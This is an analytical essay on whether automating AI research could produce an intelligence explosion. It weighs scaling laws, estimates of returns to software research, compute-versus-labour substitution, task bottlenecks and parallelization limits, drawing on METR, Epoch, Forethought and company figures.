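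Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that test results greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. His evidence is how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or well-known forecasts implied. These data are more relevant to takeoff than results on a fixed set of tasks. But four months is short, and staff may give a better system harder work, which would keep its success rate down.

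So progress looks fast and steady where answers are easy to check, and slower where they aren't. This could still slow a takeoff if AI research depends on judgment that developers can't train for directly. But the slowdown would come from the difficulty of checking answers, rather than from anything about the human level.

### Scaling laws

Developers of language models have been able to predict some of their progress from the computing power they use for training. A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as training gets larger. Error here means how badly the model predicts the next word in new text, over and above the part that no model could avoid. A simple version is:

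error = k / C^α

C is the computing power used for training, k is a constant, and α measures how quickly error falls as C grows. Cutting the error by a given percentage always takes the same multiple of computing power. If α is 0.05, which is close to early estimates for language models, developers need 1/0.9^20, or about 8.2, times as much computing power to cut the error by 10%. A second 10% cut multiplies the requirement by 8.2 again, to about 68 times the original amount. Halving the original error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

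These returns diminish steeply but without a speed bump, as on the logarithmic curve described earlier. The scaling law also doesn't measure how useful each step is. A small fall in error might turn a program that usually fails into one that usually works, or it might make no difference that a user would notice.

Developers kept moving along the curve by rapidly increasing computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, each 10% cut in error in the example takes about a year and a half.

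Better algorithms shorten this time. Researchers at Epoch AI also estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14). Algorithms therefore made training about 2.8 times as efficient each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Combined with fourfold annual growth in computing power, this is equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 11 each year (range 7 to 21). At the central estimate, a 10% cut in error takes about ten months. The wide range makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from research and how much from larger training runs.

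### Did evolution manage without the hardware?

Yudkowsky drew almost the opposite lesson from the fact that hominid brains grew only fourfold, concluding that improving intelligence "has not required exponential increases in computing power". He also thought that hardware usually contributes less to AI than software, and that predicting AI by extrapolating computing power is pointless.

If larger brains followed the scaling law in the example and nothing else changed, a fourfold increase in size would reduce error by only about 7%. Either small reductions in error produce large differences in ability or, as Yudkowsky believes, most of the improvement came from better algorithms.

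But brain size is closer to the size of a finished model than to the computing power used to train it. That computing power corresponds more to everything a brain learns in a lifetime, together with the selection that shaped it over hundreds of thousands of generations, which nobody has measured. A fourfold increase in brain size is consistent with a very large search for better designs, just as a small chess program may result from an enormous amount of training.

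The effects of hardware and software are also hard to separate. Ngo gives an example in which a better algorithm is worth more to a developer with more computers, and Yudkowsky adds that more computers are worth more to a developer with a better algorithm. AI developers increased both at once, so we can't tell from their record how much progress either alone would have produced.

### Shrinking gains on MMLU

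El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues against an intelligence explosion by comparing AI spending with results. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, rose by 16.1 points in 2021 but by only 3.6 points in 2025. Meanwhile, yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. El Louadi concludes that returns are diminishing and that the gains came from money rather than self-improvement.

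A percentage score would show these falling gains even if progress had been steady. A system that answers 88% of the questions correctly cannot gain another 16.1 points, because only 12 remain. Comparing the share of wrong answers makes more sense. A system that goes from 44% to 60.1% reduces its wrong answers from 56% to 39.9%, a fall of 29%. One that goes from 88% to 91.6% reduces them from 12% to 8.4%, a fall of 30%. By this measure the two improvements are almost equal, although one is more than four times as large in points.

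Returns diminish whether progress is measured in points or in proportional falls in errors. If the smaller improvement took nearly five times as much spending, a given proportional fall in errors became nearly five times as expensive, and the points gained per dollar fell about 21-fold. The spending figures are also uncertain. They come from PitchBook and CB Insights, which mainly track investment in businesses, and much of that money may have gone to work that could never have affected a test score.

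El Louadi also expects each improvement to take less human and computing effort once AI starts automating its own development, so he treats rising effort as evidence that no explosion is under way. In the growth equation, however, progress can accelerate even when each step takes more effort than the last, if AI supplies the extra effort fast enough. We would expect spending to rise before AI does much of the research, whether or not an explosion follows.

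El Louadi's other evidence is a graph in which AI's error falls smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated these errors by applying a scaling law to the growth in computing power used for training, rather than measuring them. The curve would be smooth however AI systems had actually performed, so it can't show that no acceleration took place.

More recent measurements suggest that progress has accelerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. On an index of test results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

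The evidence for this is hard to check, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of what METR considered most useful. The index also favors tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that results from released models alone could be read as a one-time jump with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds unreleased Anthropic models.

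Still, none of these measurements shows progress stalling as AI passes through the human range. It has been rapid on many tests, and developers have used fast-growing amounts of computing power and money to achieve it. Neither can grow many times over every year indefinitely, so progress at this pace will depend increasingly on better algorithms and on how much of the research AI can do itself.

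## Are the returns to AI research high enough for progress to feed itself?

AI systems that do their own research could improve software at an accelerating rate only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. In older technologies, r ranged from about 0.14 for corn to 5 for computer chips. Estimates for AI software run from about 0.3 to 4, and fairly small changes in the data or assumptions can move them above or below 1.

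### Papers, staff and training efficiency

Researchers estimate r for AI software in much the same way as for computer chips, by comparing how fast an output and an input have grown. The usual output is training efficiency, which triples when an equally good model takes a third as much computing power to train. The input is research effort, often approximated by the number of published papers.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used paper counts for three fields of AI. They had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they assumed efficiency had grown steadily. They warned that such data can't give precise separate values for λ and β, but hoped the ratio between them would be more reliable.

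The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models (the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and assumptions) is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had collected earlier estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Those below come from Epoch AI, which described new techniques for estimating such returns in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

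| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson gave image recognition the most weight, although its range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes values below 1. They then raised the estimate to account for improvements these figures leave out, which gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. For a world where the stock of chips stays fixed, they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2. Both adjustments are judgments, and they are about as large as the differences between most of the fields in the table.

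Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without using papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Computing takes about two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. On these figures, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96.

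Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reached a similar figure. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list several other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. Here is the r that each would imply if research effort tripled every year:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
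|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. The last two rows are meant to measure the same thing, yet one implies an r nearly twice as high as the other. Research effort is uncertain too. If it only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.6 instead of 1.

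### Ten times as fast after 17 months

Chan and colleagues worked out what would happen if AI did all the research, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right and nothing else held progress back. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39. Under full automation, the growth rate of software quality (A) is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

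The model starts from a recent estimate that training efficiency takes 4.5 months to double. The first four doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The first nine doublings take about 17 months in total. The model can't hold for much longer than that, because an unlimited number of further doublings would fit into the following two months.

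A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. This matters for the example because r determines only whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. The table repeats the calculation with other values, always starting from 4.5 months.

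| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 21 months | 6 times as fast |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 28 months | 2.4 times as fast |
| 1.40 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 152% | 30 years | about a fortieth as fast |

With the same r but a λ of 0.5, progress still accelerates, but after nine doublings it is only 2.4 times as fast as at the start. With an r of 0.7, progress slows. The first five doublings take 4.5, 6.8, 10, 16 and 24 months, and improving software about 500-fold takes three decades instead of a year and a half.

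Progress could be fast at first even if r is below 1. When AI takes over the research, the number of researchers might suddenly grow much larger, which would shorten the first doubling. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in ten months, even though progress slows throughout.

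### How much of the credit belongs to computing power?

Computing power grew quickly in the years that these estimates cover, and researchers need it to test their ideas. A software-driven intelligence explosion would have to rely on a roughly fixed stock of chips. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort and stops growing, only the remaining third can grow. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r would fall to a third of its estimated value. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the estimate from OpenAI's staff and spending becomes 0.32.

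This correction assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments. The correction is too large if researchers can easily replace experiments, and too small if they can hardly replace them at all. Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this with data from four AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

Growing computing power may also have made the discoveries themselves look more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year when tested on the largest models but only 1.5 a year on small ones. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains when developers have a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they have little.

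Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power used for training, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until developers have more computing power. Many AI researchers could then keep finding better algorithms without increasing capability, because developers wouldn't have enough chips to benefit from them.

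The same evidence has a less discouraging explanation. Developers may have found algorithms suited to very large models because they expected to build them. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for other improvements. But Forethought points out that each increase in computing power gave researchers new, easy discoveries to make at the larger scale, and that these would run out if the scale stopped changing. Both arguments are plausible, but on balance, growth in computing power has probably made r look higher than it would be with fixed hardware.

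### Missing researchers and missing improvements

Paper counts are a poor measure of research labor. Ho and Whitfill's count for language models leaves out computer vision papers, but language models use residual connections (shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network), which drew heavily on computer vision research. Adding all computer vision papers would not solve the problem, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

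As with older technologies, the estimate of r is too low if the uncounted work grew more slowly than the counted work, and too high if it grew faster. The estimate from OpenAI's figures may be too low, because OpenAI also benefited from academic research, and universities have probably added staff and computers more slowly than AI companies.

Training efficiency is also an imperfect measure of what the AI workforce would gain. The number of copies that the same chips can run depends on how much computing each copy uses, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the price of running a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, while the computing needed to train one halved every eight months. Measured by running costs, r would be more than twice as high. However, those prices also reflect cheaper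 chips and lower profit margins, so some of the difference does not come from better software.

The estimates may undervalue more capable researchers. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace an exceptional one, and Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write coherently, would have achieved little. Accounting for this would raise r. But measuring research output by intelligence instead of efficiency would lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly. It is therefore unclear whether the estimates of r are too high or too low.

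Leaving out improvements made after pretraining makes the estimates too low. Developers improve a pretrained model by training it further on particular skills, giving it tools and finding better ways to prompt it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that this work makes models three times more efficient each year. If pretraining also gives a threefold gain, efficiency would grow ninefold a year, and r would double if research effort grew at the same rate as before.

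The two quantified corrections nearly cancel out. Dividing Ho and Whitfill's estimates by three to account for fixed computing power, then doubling them to account for the missing improvements, gives an r of about 0.8 to 1.3. This calculation ignores how much algorithms depend on scale, which would lower r, and any special value of more capable researchers, which would raise it.

The growth equation may fail when the workforce expands very quickly. Economists developed it for economies where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress immediately. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, so the equation probably overstates how fast software would improve just after a sudden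 expansion, even if the estimate of r is right.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of the existing records will settle much and propose experiments instead. One would measure how much of the gain in efficiency comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Researchers could, for example, train old and new algorithms on the same text, then repeat the comparison with newer text. If data explain most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. But it would still be possible, because AI systems can filter data, write new problems and help build the environments where other systems practice.

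Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to progress. A third experiment would test algorithms that work in small training runs in progressively larger ones, to see how reliably the results hold. The largest run would need as much computing power as training a leading AI model, which few organizations can afford.

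A reader of the post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The reader suggested studying the tasks that AI would have to automate, and whether AI is getting better at learning from few examples or at continuing to learn while in use. Those studies would help predict when AI could take over the research, but not whether the research would then get harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

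Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives to varying the number of people on a project. A company could vary the amount of AI labor instead. Even more cheaply, it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of companies' research spending goes to running AI systems that do research, which is one of the most important numbers for judging how much of the work has shifted from people to AI.

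### How much of the research does AI do?

All these estimates of r are for a future in which AI does all the research. Companies say that AI already does some of it. According to figures Chan and colleagues collected, AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

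According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's employees wrote code and documents themselves until 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which can write and edit entire files.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and no outsider has confirmed them. Anthropic produced the 26% figure by having its own models rate how much of each piece of work AI had led. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in nearly all work of this kind, which is a much weaker claim than that AI leads it.

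Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not speed up much. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74% as long, so research would be only 35% faster. AI would have to do 90% of the project to make research ten times as fast. AI also helps people with the parts they still lead, so the real gain could be larger, but the last tasks to be automated would still limit the speedup.

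Independent tests of AI working alone are less impressive than the companies' figures. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two leading contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and a budget of up to $10,000, but AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

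*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. People often say that these agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, they might bring quick gains on a neglected problem but very little on one that experts have worked on for years. Experts have already spent years on most of the best-known AI research problems.

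AI's judgment also appears to be improving. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI progress could start to sustain its own acceleration before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. To test for it, they trace one round of the loop in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and that research improves the software again.

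They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has gone with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. If r is 1, keeping up the pace after each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point rise doubles research effort, or roughly 15% per point.

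Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold of 15% per point. To reach it, AI would have had to make research around ten times as productive.

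The true figure for this period could well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the staff overestimated their gains, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% per point. Research effort also depends on more than human labor. If labor accounts for a third of it, making people four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

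However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which the average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, the latest models would be adding about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2.1, as the highest estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the 9% average would exceed it.

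Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. Models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than those from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests its researchers find AI much more useful than before. But it also means the input to research has grown, so later gains may have taken more effort than earlier ones.

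A 2026 METR note by two of the paper's authors calls these calculations "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The data suggest that the loop was still too weak, on average, to sustain itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but they are too uncertain to show how close the newest systems are to the threshold. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up doesn't settle this either, because one speedup need not lead to another.

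Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts it to 50.5. Training never becomes more than twice as efficient, however much AI improves that process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Progress might then come in spurts, each lasting until the parts that AI can't yet improve use most of the remaining computing power.

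## How fast could a takeoff go, and what would stop it?

If r for AI software is above 1 and AI systems can do all the research, progress accelerates in the growth equation. In the previous section's example, it becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. The only input in that example is research labour, which would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI system generates about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day, so those computers could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than current ones.

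Twenty million AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. They might be unable to do some essential tasks, and they would often have to wait for each other's results. A training run would also take as long for them as for anyone else. Any of these limits could slow or prevent a takeoff, even with r above 1.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of experiments?

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the number of researchers grows but the stock of chips does not. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they don't change the mix, σ is 0, and the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

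Whitfill and Wu combine research computing K and research labour L in a standard formula:

research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on computing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes as labour increases if computing stays fixed at 1 and γ is 0.5.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
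|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research effort. The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, which is the same as r exceeding 1. If σ equals 1, labour's contribution shrinks in proportion to its weight, so (1−γ)λ has to exceed β. The previous section used this case when it cut r to a third of its value because computing made up two thirds of research effort. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, and point out that human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

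To estimate σ, they used the large fall in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In their first specification, all research computing counts equally. Each doubling of pay relative to the price of computing went with about six times as much computing per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, researchers could easily make up for a lack of computing.

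The second specification counts experiments that are close in size to the company's largest model. If a company's research computing grows tenfold, but so does the computing needed to train its largest model, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because models grew faster than computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

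Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. In the first estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

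The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models, and the evidence is mixed. Developers can already use scaling laws to predict some features of large models from very small ones. But the transformer brings only modest gains in small models, so researchers who tested it only at that scale might have underestimated it.

If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest model as from a full-sized one, they could run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this raises the limit on research effort but doesn't remove it. For progress to keep accelerating, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest other ways around the limit, such as choosing approaches that use less computing or finding improvements that need no experiments.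 More efficient algorithms may not get around the limit by themselves, because they reduce the computing needed for the experiments and for the largest model by the same proportion.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. AI research can cope with this better than most fields because an AI system can test a change to a program and quickly learn from the result.

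### Tasks that AI cannot do

Thorstad's broader objection is about bottlenecks. AI progress depends on improving many components, including computation, storage and search, and a single component that is hard to improve could hold back the rest. *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper, compares this to the way a bottle's neck limits how fast liquid can flow out.

One reader replied that the components are not independent. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to produce more. Another reader objected that the same argument would have wrongly predicted that bottlenecks would stop AI from surpassing people at chess. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that developers can get around some bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the strength of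 bottlenecks as something to measure in each field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to measure them for AI research. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but people still have to do the rest, which eventually limits the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

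The tasks left to people limit total research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, research can rise to at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone. σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is a factor of 10 when σ is 0, but about 370 at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, which represents only moderate substitution between tasks.

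Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). At that value, each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed for progress to accelerate. The estimate for capability is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), which implies that each doubling of research input raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold.

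The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a longer horizon would not automate the short tasks that AI still fails, or research whose results are hard to check.

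The efficiency estimate is uncertain for a different reason, which is that Tadepalli's sources disagree widely. They put the yearly gain anywhere from 9%, counting only improvements that work equally well at any scale, to 3.2-fold. With research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year, those figures imply returns of 0.1 and 1.4. When he drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and the return for efficiency was the smaller of the two in 80%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu describe could still limit an AI industry that met both of his conditions. It also leaves out full automation and AI with better research judgment than any person, which might make an explosion easier.

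The limits on software research matter less if AI can also improve and produce chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several linked sectors, where progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not prevent this as long as AI took over the other tasks quickly enough. Nobody knows whether AI would do so, because there are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

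Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop would sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. But the loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower. A company can use better software in its research almost immediately, while new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

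### Work that has to happen in order

The growth equation places no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Even if λ is only 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers make progress a million times as fast. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

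The number of researchers who can work usefully at once is therefore limited, but better tools can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and assumes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

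Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Then r is 2, and each doubling of software quality requires 1.41 times as much research effort to keep the pace steady. Once there are more researchers than can usefully contribute, the outcome depends on how much each doubling raises that limit.

| Rise in the limit per doubling of software quality | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 71% |
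| 1.68 times | 84% |
| 1.41 times | 100% |
| No rise | 141% |

The limit doesn't affect the acceleration in the first row. Progress accelerates more slowly in the second row, stays exponential in the third and slows down in the last, even though r is 2 in every row. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed computing power and human labour, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so we may not learn much about the limit from past data.

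Trammell sees two main reasons for a limit in AI research. Some calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments side by side but can't shorten each one indefinitely. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other and combine their results. AI systems may do this much better than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But current copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to see when more agents stop helping.

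### The minimum length of a round

Even if AI systems could work together perfectly, each round of AI improving AI would take some time, which Ord calls the generation time. In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But in practice, researchers have to finish an improvement before they can use it.

This matters because r above 1 implies that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Let T_n be the length of round n, and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Ord proves that growth made up of separate rounds reaches infinity in finite time only if it meets two conditions:

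T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

The first, which he calls the Zeno condition, is that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The second, the boundlessness condition, is that the total gains exceed any given level. Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so A is finite at every date, however much each round adds. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all finish within two years, and A reaches infinity even if each round adds only one unit.

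In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example similar to Yudkowsky's three-year calculation for chips. Computers first take two years to double in speed. AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than six months.

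| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 |
| 5 | – | 64 |
| 10 | – | 65,536 |

With the minimum, speed grows exponentially, quadrupling every year, instead of reaching infinity. That is still much faster than the original pace of one doubling every two years, which would make computers only 32 times as fast after ten years.

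Growth can also outpace every exponential without becoming infinite. Suppose each six-month round squares A instead of doubling it. Starting from 2, A goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and reaches about 4.3 billion after five rounds, or two and a half years. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but each round still takes six months, so A is finite at every date. Ord therefore says that the length of a round and the doubling time need separate measurements.

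Nobody knows how short the rounds of AI research could become. Training runs can now take three months or more, while in the 17-month example the tenth doubling would take about 12 days. Developers could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Ord notes that some rounds already take seconds, such as when an AI system redesigns the software that manages its own work. But this improves only a small part of the system, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. By contrast, developing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades.

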